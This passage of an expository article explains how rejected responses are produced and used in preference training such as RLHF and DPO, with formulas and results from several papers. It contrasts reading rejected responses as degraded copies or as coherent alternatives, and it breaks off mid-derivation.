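# Rejected responses in preference learning: degraded copies or genuine alternatives

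## How preference training uses a rejected response

In preference training, a language model learns from comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers use preference training to make models more helpful, to teach them which requests to refuse and, more recently, to improve their reasoning.

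Preference training comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, after supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers to instructions. It requires only a judgment of which of two answers is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on these methods, describes this as far easier, for both people and AI judges, than producing the good answers that fine-tuning requires.

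"Chosen" and "rejected" are technical terms. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) glosses them as "winning" and "losing", which is more accurate because the rejected response lost one comparison. Some rejected responses are false or dangerous, while others are good answers that were compared with a better one.

### From a prompt to a stored pair

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which documents a family of Japanese and English models, describes a recent recipe. Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sea salty?" A language model is a probability distribution over possible responses, so drawing from it several times gives different answers. The developers draw four from their fine-tuned model. A second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then scores each answer for helpfulness with a whole number from 1 to 10, under instructions that mention correctness and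 depth among other things. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response, and the lowest-scoring answer becomes the rejected response.

The developers keep a helpfulness pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and the worst scored at least 2 points lower. They also discard a pair if one response is more than one and a half times as long as the other, since the model might otherwise learn from the difference in length. About 154,000 pairs remained for the smaller of the two models and 144,000 for the larger. Training uses the prompt and the two responses in order of preference, without their scores.

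Under those thresholds, an answer with a fairly high score can still be rejected. If the four answers about the sea score 9, 8, 8 and 7, the 7 is the rejected response, but a 7 would be the chosen response for a prompt whose answers score 7, 6, 5 and 4. For safety prompts, the judge uses a scale of 1 to 5 and a one-point gap is enough, so an answer that scores 4 can be rejected.

In the older version of this pipeline, people judged the responses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A contractor ranked between four and nine responses to one prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into all possible pairs, which makes 6 pairs from four responses and 36 from nine. The third-best of four responses therefore loses two comparisons and wins one,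 so the same person's ranking makes it both a rejected and a chosen response to the same prompt. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so in roughly a quarter of cases another contractor would have swapped the labels.

People can often say how strongly they prefer one response to another. Some early projects gave labellers an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Lambert reports that the developers still reduced the answer to a binary signal before training.

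### Turning comparisons into scores

A pile of orderings is not yet something a model can climb towards. The usual bridge is a statistical rule that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, and which also serves to rate sports teams from their results. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response winning against another depends on the two scores:

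$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance.

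The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding a hundred to both leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. Two excellent responses can produce the same record of wins and losses as two dreadful ones, however many times the responses in each pair are compared. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two scoring functions predict the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

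In practice the score comes from a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number instead of text. Write $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The reward model learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the stored pairs. The loss for one pair is 0.69 when the two responses score the same. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 and climbs to 2.13 when it trails by 2. Since shifting all the scores changes nothing, Ouyang and colleagues had to pin the scale down by hand, and did so by setting the average score of their human-written example answers to zero.

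### Raising the reward without drifting too far

With a reward model in place, the next job is to change the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy. The goal is a high average reward, less a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

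The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities $\pi$ have moved from the reference model's $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is zero when the two are identical. The setting $\beta$ (beta) controls how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a smaller beta lets the policy move further from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is reliable only for responses like the ones it was trained on, and a policy trained only to maximize reward may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

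Ouyang and colleagues pursued this goal with reinforcement learning. The policy writes a new response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy based on the score. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The rejected response influences the policy only indirectly, by helping to train the reward model. Its text is not used after that, because the policy learns from its own responses.

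### The DPO loss and what each step does

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model and brings the rejected text back into contact with the policy. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known result, a formula for the policy that best meets the goal above under any given reward, and solved it for the reward. A response's reward then equals

$$\hat{r}(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

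plus a quantity that depends on the prompt alone. That extra quantity is very hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, so it cancels. The remaining expression is the implicit reward. It is positive for a response that the policy now gives more probability than the reference model does, and negative for one that it gives less. Putting it into the reward-model loss produces the DPO loss:

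$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log \pi(y_c\mid x) - \log \pi(y_r\mid x)\big] - \beta\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The first inner bracket is the chosen response's lead over the rejected one under the policy, and the second is the same lead under the reference model.

Training lowers this loss in small steps, each one against the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

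$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat{r}(x,y_r) - \hat{r}(x,y_c)\big)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_c\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

In the last bracket, one term raises the probability of the chosen response and the other lowers that of the rejected response. The $\sigma$ term in front sets the weight of both. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are the same, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. Suppose that later the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 2 and that of the rejected response has fallen by 2. With beta at 0.5, the value in the LLM-jp-4 recipe, the weight drops to 0.12 and the pair contributes little to further training. If the two had moved the opposite way, the weight would be 0.88, so a pair the model ranks wrongly has more effect on the update. With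 beta at 0.1 the correctly ranked pair would still have a weight of 0.40, so a small beta lets the policy move further from its starting point.

The weighting seems to be necessary, because the model could degenerate when Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without it. Whether a pair counts as wrongly ranked depends on a comparison with the reference model. A policy can still give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one and count as ranking the pair correctly, provided it has shifted far enough toward the preferred response relative to the reference model. Each training step aims to raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one, but it is harder to predict where the two probabilities will end up after thousands of steps on thousands of pairs.

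This formula leaves out two kinds of information. The first is the size of the preference. The weight depends on the policy's current ranking, not on how much better the judge thought the chosen response was, so a 9 that beat a 7 is treated the same as a 9 that beat a 2. Lambert lists this equal treatment of all pairs among DPO's weaknesses. The second is the location of the fault. The log-probability of a response is a sum over all its tokens, the words and word fragments from which the model builds text, so training pushes down the sound parts of a rejected response along with the unsound ones. In the LLM-jp-4 recipe, the judge was told to go mainly by the final answer, but the loss covers the entire response, so training also pushes down sensible reasoning that led up to a final slip.

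DPO caught on because it is simpler than PPO and worked about as well. In the original experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters, its summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time with GPT-4 as judge, against 57% for PPO. DPO is still in use. LLM-jp-4, for example, was trained with it straight after supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning.

### Where rejected responses come from

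The loss treats all rejected responses alike, but they arise in different ways. *DCRM* (2025), a study of what makes a preference pair useful, sorts preference datasets by whether both responses come from the same model and by what determines which one is preferred.

The simplest source of rejected responses is a second sample from the model in training, as in the LLM-jp-4 recipe and the original outline of DPO. Training then pushes against something the model actually tends to produce. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of large models, describes a mixture of sources. Several open models answer each prompt, a judge compares the answers two at a time, and the answer with the most wins becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is either the answer of the model in training, if it came third or lower, or the runner-up, which is unlikely to be a bad answer because the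 competing models are capable.

Another model can also supply the rejected response with no judge involved. For the reasoning version of *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models, the developers took every chosen response from Qwen3 32B and every rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about a fiftieth of the size. They labeled responses by which model wrote them and did not check that the rejected one was worse. On an easy question, it may well have been just as good. The developers filtered the chosen responses but deliberately left the rejected ones unfiltered, reasoning that an incorrect rejected response might provide a useful contrast.

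Editing is a third source of rejected responses. A developer can damage a good answer and reject the damaged copy, or improve an answer and reject the original. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the second method for one of its two sets of pairs, preferring a refined solution to an unrefined one that follows the same strategy. In the other set, the rejected response solves the problem with a different strategy that scored lower on that problem.

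People can also write one response in a pair, and it may well be the chosen one. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways of teaching a model to refuse unsafe requests, both with the model's ordinary answer as the rejected response. When the chosen response was a refusal written by a person, the model refused too often and lost some of its earlier abilities. Neither problem appeared when the model itself had written the refusal under a special instruction. The developers explain that the human refusals were improbable text for the model, so training had to change it a lot to make it produce them. If they are right, the model was learning to write like someone else from pairs meant only to teach it to refuse.

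A stored preference pair records little about how the rejected response was produced. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. To get a rejected response, the developer leaves out the rule about the letter, then stores the resulting poem under the full prompt. The poem fits the request that produced it, but the data labels it the same way as a wrong sum or dangerous advice, and the DPO loss lowers its probability by the same formula. The pair records that this poem was worse than another one for this prompt. Whether training should make the model write fewer such poems or just teach it to notice the rule about the letter g depends on what kind of response was rejected.

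## Two ways to read a rejected response

On the corruption reading, a rejected response is a good response that something has spoiled. The goldfish poem that ignored the rule about the letter g would then be a correct poem with something missing. On the alternative reading, a rejected response is a coherent behavior of its own, and the same poem is a sound answer to a slightly different request.

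### What each reading claims

On the corruption reading, there is a good response $y^*$ and a degrading operation $g$, such as changing a digit, deleting a sentence or inserting a false claim. The rejected response is the result:

$$y_r = g(y^*)$$

The good response may be the chosen response in the same pair or one that nobody stored. Either way, the rejected response is not better than the good one in any respect. A model can learn only the effect of $g$ from it, so it is useful only as an example of what to avoid.

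On the alternative reading, the rejected response is a draw from a second policy $\pi'$, which differs from the desired one in its aim, style, values or interpretation of the prompt:

$$y_r \sim \pi'(y \mid x)$$

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, offer a way to write down what such a policy might be good for. In their model, the utility $u$ of a response depends on the intent $i$ of the person who wrote the prompt. A judge sees the prompt, guesses the intent and prefers one response to another with probability

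$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid i) = \sigma\big(u(i,y_1) - u(i,y_2)\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with scores that depend on the user's intent. People with different intents can send the same prompt, so the same answer to a medical question may lose when a patient asks and win when a doctor asks.

The two definitions overlap, because a good policy followed by a degrading operation still gives every response some probability and is therefore also a policy. The word "coherent" distinguishes them, and research on children's arithmetic suggests a workable meaning for it. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) drew on thousands of students' tests, mostly in subtraction. They call a child's errors systematic if some faulty procedure, or bug, produces exactly the wrong answers the child gave. Nearly all the bugs were small variations on the correct procedure. For instance, a child might borrow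 in every column, perhaps after practicing only on examples that needed borrowing.

That child follows a faulty procedure faithfully, and nobody alters the answers afterwards. A rejected response can likewise come from a faulty procedure and still be coherent. The corruption reading applies when the response itself has been damaged.

### Three places where the assumption can enter

A developer can adopt the corruption reading when making the responses, counting votes on them or choosing a loss. A developer who avoids it at one of these steps can still adopt it at another.

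Some methods make rejected responses by corrupting correct ones. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, took correct solutions to mathematics problems and had the model that wrote them insert a small error in each step, changing about ten tokens. Other methods produce coherent responses and count them as wrong. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a test for reward models in which some of the wrong answers are responses to a slightly rewritten prompt. These may answer the rewritten prompt well but are off-topic for the original.

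People can also disagree about a pair, whatever the origin of its responses. Suppose three annotators prefer response A and a fourth prefers B. A majority vote stores A as chosen and B as rejected, and drops the fourth opinion as if it were a mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets with several votes per pair and found that most disagreements had causes other than mistakes, such as different tastes in answer length.

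Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate the possible causes in a formula for the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ the effect of the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ the annotator's stable tendencies, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ the effect of tiredness, distraction and other passing influences. Every term after $\mu_j$ counts as error, so an annotator's reliable preference for short answers is treated as error, just as the effects of tiredness are. For value-laden tasks, Chew and colleagues extend the formula so that the true label can differ between annotators. Similarly, some economic models of random choice attribute inconsistent choices to error, and others attribute them to taste.

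The choice of loss can also imply the corruption reading. DPO treats all rejected responses alike, regardless of how many people preferred them. That is reasonable when a rejected response differs from the chosen one only by a fault, but it is harder to justify for the smaller model's ordinary answers in the *Olmo 3* pairs.

### Coherence and acceptability

A coherent response need not be a good one. A response is coherent if some rule, aim or interpretation of the prompt produces it and would produce matching responses to other prompts. It is acceptable if it would satisfy a reasonable person who sent that prompt. Either property can occur without the other:

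| | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent** | "1963" as the date of Malaysia's independence | "170" as 130% of 40, from adding the two numbers |
| **Not coherent** | A true statement that results from a random change to another true statement | "54" as 130% of 40, from changing a digit in the correct answer |

The correct answer to the percentage question is 52. If an editor changes it to 54, the new answer doesn't help predict how the editor would change the next calculation. Xu and colleagues found that miscalculations, wrong substitutions and dropped terms made up about 75% of the mistakes of one small model, Qwen2-7B, and then chose their planted errors to resemble real ones. A model that makes such a mistake unprompted may be following a faulty rule, but a planted copy of the mistake is not evidence for or against that.

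If a student is asked for 130% of 40 and adds the two numbers, they get 170. Writers of multiple-choice tests look for wrong answers like this, called distractors, because each one points to a particular misconception. In *LOOKALIKE*, Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) trained language models to produce distractors. Their data contained 1,434 mathematics questions for students aged 10 to 13, each with three distractors and a teacher's description of the error behind each one. Given a question and an error, the model has to give the answer that a student making that error would reach. For a student who finds 13% of 40 instead of 130%, that answer is 5.2. An ordinary fine-tuned model gave 12, which is incorrect and does not follow from the stated error.

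Parikh and colleagues' data also include the equation $(x+2)(x-7)=0$, whose solutions are −2 and 7. A student who copies the constants from the brackets answers 2 and −7. One who copies them without their signs answers 2 and 7, and one who makes them both negative answers −2 and −7. In one training set, the chosen response for each error is the answer it leads to, and the rejected responses are the answers the other errors lead to. Each wrong answer is therefore chosen for one prompt and rejected for two others, and the correct solution appears in no pair. Training on such pairs, alternating DPO with supervised fine-tuning, raised the share of distractors that matched the teachers' from 44.8% to 51.4%. In the main method, the rejected responses are the model's own attempts that don't match the expected distractor, so even 52 would be a rejected response to the percentage question if the model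 wrote it.

Corrupting a good response can produce another good response, as happens with databases that store facts as triples, such as "France, contains, Paris". *Combining Two And Three-Way Embeddings Models for Link Prediction in Knowledge Bases* (2015) describes a ranking loss that makes true triples score above false ones. These databases often contain no false triples, so the training procedure makes some by replacing one element of a true triple at random. Replacing Paris with Lyon gives another true triple, which is then wrongly labeled false. *HaSa* (2023) shows that training then pushes the representation of such a triple away from where it should be. Choosing replacements that are harder to tell from the truth produces far more of these mislabeled triples.

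Malaysia's independence can defensibly be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Hidden Consensus* to show what happens when training keeps a single winner. If most annotators prefer 1957, then 1963 becomes a rejected response, with the same label as 170 or 54. Chua and colleagues point out that a ranking alone does not show whether a losing answer is valid.

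Refusals don't always fall in the same place in the table. They are usually coherent, since a model that declines one request tends to decline similar ones, but their acceptability depends on the prompt and on who is judging. In one pair from Zhang and colleagues, the prompt asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the U.S. government. One response refuses, while the other discusses what such a game would need. Annotators disagreed about which was better, so whichever response is rejected is coherent and was preferred by some of them.

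### Tests for a particular response

One way to tell which kind of rejected response a pair contains is to check whether the same difference between chosen and rejected responses recurs across prompts. Brown and VanLehn credited a child with a bug, as opposed to an unintended slip, only if the bug accounted for the answers on an entire test, which made coincidence unlikely. Votes can be checked the same way by having an annotator judge the same pair twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats low consistency between the two judgments as a sign that the annotator had no preference and answered only because the task required it.

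A difference can also recur because a developer applied the same damage to every pair, for example with a script that deletes the last sentence of each response. It therefore helps to state the rule that generates the rejected response and check what input it needs. The rule "add the two numbers" needs only the question, while "delete the last sentence" needs a finished response, which indicates that it is a degrading operation.

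The rule should also predict responses that its author hasn't seen, because an ingenious person can invent a rule for any single answer, even 54. "Add the two numbers" predicts that the same student will give 70 as 20% of 50. Brown and VanLehn further require that their theory not generate procedures so absurd that experts agree no child would follow them.

To judge whether anyone should want the response, one can ask whether an informed person would endorse it, since neither recurrence nor a rule shows that anyone should. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for a related problem. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and recorded whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, with a reason for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed everyone's reasons, including their own, without names attached.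 A label counted as an error if the annotators who gave it no longer endorsed any of their reasons for it. The annotators upheld 88.6% of their own reasons.

The result can depend on whose endorsement counts. In one item, a newspaper price might be "as low as 5 or 6 cents" according to the first sentence and could be as much as $5 according to the second. One annotator called this a contradiction and withdrew the label on review, but two of the other three accepted the explanation. The equivalent for preference pairs would be to show the rejected response's supporters the case for the chosen one. A student who answered 170 would probably give up that answer after seeing how percentages work, but someone from Sarawak who answered 1963 would probably keep theirs after hearing about Malaya in 1957.

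Pitis and colleagues suggest another form of this test. Their dataset has more than 20,000 examples in which every preference reverses under a different stated context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay with nutritional facts is better for a student's nutrition project, while another criterion favors an essay on the economics of the food industry. To test a rejected response, one can try to write a context in which it would be the better one. Someone in that context must plausibly write the original prompt, or else every response passes. A teacher writing a multiple-choice test has good reason to want 170 as a wrong answer choice, but would not ask for it with the question "What is 130% of 40?"

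A comparison can also hide that both responses are good, so it helps to check whether the rejected one would be acceptable on its own. Malik and colleagues include 102 prompts with several equally valid answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". They give a reward model credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one, and for leaving a wider gap between correct and incorrect answers than among the correct ones. "Green" can then score slightly below "red" but well above a wrong answer. When Chua and colleagues had Malaysian participants judge each response alone, most prompts had more than one response that a majority accepted.

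Pairwise data do not contain these separate judgments. KTO trains on single responses labeled desirable or undesirable, but developers can get these labels by splitting pairs, in which case a rejected response is labeled undesirable even though no one judged it alone. The test also needs a judge who can recognize the fault. A reader who does not check the arithmetic may accept 54 at the end of a long, otherwise correct solution.

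### From "judged worse" to "should be less likely"

Training against rejected responses rests on an argument that people rarely write out in full:

1. A judge preferred the chosen response to the rejected one for this prompt.
2. The judge had a real preference and reported it correctly.
3. Other people who might send this prompt would share the preference.
4. Whatever the model writes in place of the rejected response will be better.
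5. Therefore, training should make the rejected response less likely for this prompt.

The data record only the judge's choice, which may not measure a real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes that the annotator may have had no view, may have made one up on the spot, or may have been working with a faulty questionnaire. Under the corruption reading, this uncertainty is resolved when a developer planted the fault in the rejected response, since the developer already knows which response is worse. The alternative reading accepts that the judge's preference was real, but adds that a dissenting judge's preference may have been just as real.

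The two readings conflict most over whether other users would share the preference. Pitis and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances and "non-basic" otherwise. They argue that many preference judgments, perhaps most, are non-basic. The corruption reading treats the judgment as basic. This is reasonable for 54 and 170, because neither answer is useful to anyone who wants to know 130% of 40, even though 170 is coherent. The claim that other users would share the preference fails for 1963, because some of the people who would ask the question would accept that answer.

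The claim still fails if we average over users. Suppose 70% of the people who send a prompt prefer response A by 1 point of utility, and 30% prefer response B by 2 points. The average difference is $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 2 = 0.1$ in favor of A. Making B rarer then means that the 30% with the most at stake get their preferred response less often.

Even if everyone agrees that the rejected response is worse than the chosen one, it may be better than most of what the model would otherwise write. The formula from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO makes this exact. The policy that earns the most reward, after the penalty for leaving the reference model, is

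$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives four answers a probability of 25% each, their rewards are 2, 1.5, 0 and 0, and beta is 1. The best policy gives them 53%, 32%, 7% and 7%. The second answer loses to the first in any fair comparison, yet its probability should rise from 25% to 32%. A pair made of those two answers cannot reveal this, because it carries information only about the difference between their scores.

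The corruption reading fills this gap with the assumption that the repaired response replaces the damaged one, so probability moves from 54 to 52. On the alternative reading, there may be nothing to repair. Probability that leaves 1963 might go to 1957 or to a year that no one would defend.

Developers usually want training on one prompt to affect others, and the alternative reading suggests how it could. If 170 comes from a rule, training against it may weaken the rule and correct the model's answers to many other percentage questions. Under the corruption reading, the error is a single planted slip with no such rule behind it, so any wider benefit has to come from something more general, such as closer attention to arithmetic. Training can also do harm on other prompts when the rejected response is both coherent and acceptable. If the careful answer about the video game loses to a refusal,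 the model may learn to refuse other questions about fictional politics that it could have answered well.

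## Rejected responses made by degrading good ones

When a developer damages a good response and uses the result as the rejected one, the rejected response is a degraded copy by construction. Developers also have other ways to get a response they expect to be worse, such as using a weaker model, and these don't always involve damaging a good response.

### Planted errors and added noise

To train the 2024 version of Llama 3 that reads images, Meta's developers had a text-only language model edit conversations from supervised fine-tuning to introduce subtle but meaningful mistakes, such as a changed object or a wrong calculation. They used the original answer as the chosen response and the edited answer as the rejected one. If a picture shows a red bus beside two cyclists, the rejected response might describe a blue bus beside two cyclists. The rest of the answer is still true, and the error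 comes from the edit rather than from a model misreading the picture.

They made similar edits for the reward model, changing words that depend on the image, such as numbers and visible text. A description with one wrong color reads as well as the true one, so the reward model has to use the image to tell them apart.

The label can still be wrong if the original answer contains a mistake. The editing model could not see the picture, so if the original answer gave the wrong color for the bus, an edit might accidentally correct it.

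D-REX, a 2019 method from robotics and game playing, degrades behavior instead of text. It adds random actions to behavior copied from demonstrations and ranks noisier results lower. A robot arm that jerks at random isn't pursuing a different aim, so it makes sense to treat the noisy behavior as a degraded copy, provided the original was good enough for noise to make it worse.

A little noise may not degrade a response. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) create more pairs with the same label by adding small random changes to the embeddings of both responses, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent them. They prove that, under certain conditions, the chosen response's lead shrinks by no more than an amount that depends on the noise and on how accurately their method reconstructs the embeddings. If the original lead was large enough, a noisy copy of the chosen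 response still beats the rejected one.

### A good answer to another instruction

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) make rejected responses by changing the instruction. A language model first answers an instruction, which gives the chosen response. It then writes a closely related instruction with a different meaning, along with a high-quality answer to it. This second answer becomes the rejected response to the original instruction. For example, if the original instruction asks for the causes of the French Revolution, the rejected response might describe its consequences.

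Wang and colleagues call the new instruction "noisy", but the rejected response is a good answer to it. Like the goldfish poem, the response answers a different question, so it is a genuine alternative by design.

They use these pairs to train a judge. Llama-3-70B-Instruct sees both responses in random order and writes up to 15 judgments, each with its reasoning. The researchers keep one judgment that picks the intended winner. If none does, they discard the example. They then fine-tune the model on the kept judgments. After five rounds, the model's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two responses, had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%. Training the same model on a human-labeled dataset gave 85.6%.

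The loss covers only the text of the judgment, so this training never directly lowers the probability of the good answer about consequences. Training a policy on the same pair with DPO would lower that answer's probability for the question about causes. This is the right outcome for that question, but nothing in the pair keeps the probability from also falling for the question the answer was written for.

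### Improving the response instead

Annotators for the Llama 3 vision data could also correct the response they had chosen. The edited response then ranked first, the chosen response second and the rejected response third, so the chosen response was the less preferred one when paired with its edited version.

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues build a whole dataset this way with a method called CLAIR. The model being trained, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers a prompt. GPT-4-turbo then revises the answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging, while changing as little as possible. In one example, the revision corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three and keeps most of the surrounding text. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one.

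The rejected response is what the model ordinarily writes, not a degraded copy, and the chosen response is a revision of it. The two differ about as they would if someone had planted an error in the chosen response. Some of the rejected responses may already have been adequate.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared CLAIR with three other datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. In the first, GPT-4-turbo judged two answers from the model being trained. The second used existing judgments of answers from other models. In the third, called Stronger Preferred, GPT-4-turbo wrote a new answer from scratch, which was always preferred to the model's own.

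The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The model initially scored 41.45%. With the best loss function for each dataset and the best of 18 checkpoints, CLAIR raised the score by 7.65 points, judged pairs of the model's own answers by 4.65, and judged pairs from other models by 2.70.

However, CLAIR's lead depends on the loss function. Its best result came with APO-zero, a loss from the same paper designed to raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. Under DPO, CLAIR gained only 0.55 points, compared with 4.00 for judged pairs of the model's own answers. On a second version of the test, the two were nearly level under DPO, at 5.05 and 5.20. The judged pairs also did better on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model grades the answers.

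Stronger Preferred is the most informative comparison with CLAIR, because both take their rejected responses from the same model and their chosen responses from GPT-4-turbo. Even the best Stronger Preferred checkpoint lost 5 points under DPO. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone gained 2.45 points, so the GPT-4-turbo answers were useful and the harm came from contrasting them with the rejected ones. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that two separately written answers differ in many ways unrelated to quality, and that the model can learn from any of them.

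### A weaker model's answer

Pairing responses from two models can work much better than that. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can improve by comparing two responses that are both no better than its own. They hypothesized that the quality gap between the responses, which they call the delta, can be enough.

They first tested this with something they could count, the number of sections with bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 such sections per response on average. They trained it on responses with a fixed number of sections, either by imitation of the chosen response or by DPO on a pair:

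| Training | Sections in chosen response | Sections in rejected response | Average sections afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Imitation | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| Imitation | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Imitation | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three sections lowered the number of sections it wrote, as expected, since it already wrote about six. Training it with DPO to prefer three sections to two raised the number to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversed pairs lowered the number and equal pairs barely changed it, so the increase came from the difference in section count within each pair, not from DPO itself. This result fits the corruption reading's view of a rejected response as a direction to move away from. It also shows a danger of that view, because the pairs didn't indicate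 how far to move.

The effect was far smaller when the responses differed in general quality instead of headings. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller related model with 3 billion parameters. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it instead to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2.

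The largest experiment replaced the preference data of Tülu 3, an open 8B model. Its developers had collected answers to 271,000 prompts from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and used GPT-4o to score them, for about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the fine-tuned starting model. They took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected response from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and used no judge.

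The starting model averaged 57.2 over 11 benchmarks, close to Qwen 2.5 3B's 57.5. After DPO it averaged 63.4, compared with 63.0 using the original Tülu 3 data. Even training on pairs from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B raised the average to 59.3, although the better of those two models scored only 45.8.

Model size is only a rough guide to which response is better. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models and preferred the rejected response in the rest. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9, so correcting these apparent mistakes brought no overall gain.

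Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B. Results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Once the chosen responses were about as good as those of the model in training, making them better helped little. Other research finds that the quality of the chosen response matters more and that the quality of the rejected one matters little.

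Training on two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, left the model worse than before. Both responses in these pairs were much stronger than the model's own, and both became less probable during training (likelihood displacement). Geng and colleagues hypothesize that the model was learning to avoid good behavior. If they are right, the label "rejected" was misleading for this model, which could have improved by imitating the 14B model's answers.

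### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes. A model is a vector $\theta$ that labels an input $x$ as 1 if $\theta \cdot x \geq 0$ and as 0 otherwise. The true labels come from a vector $\theta^*$ of length 1. Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, label each input $y_c$ and $y_r$, and a student learns to prefer the first teacher's label. For one input, the student moves in the direction

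$$\nabla\big[\log p(y_c \mid x) - \log p(y_r \mid x)\big] = (y_c - y_r)\,x$$

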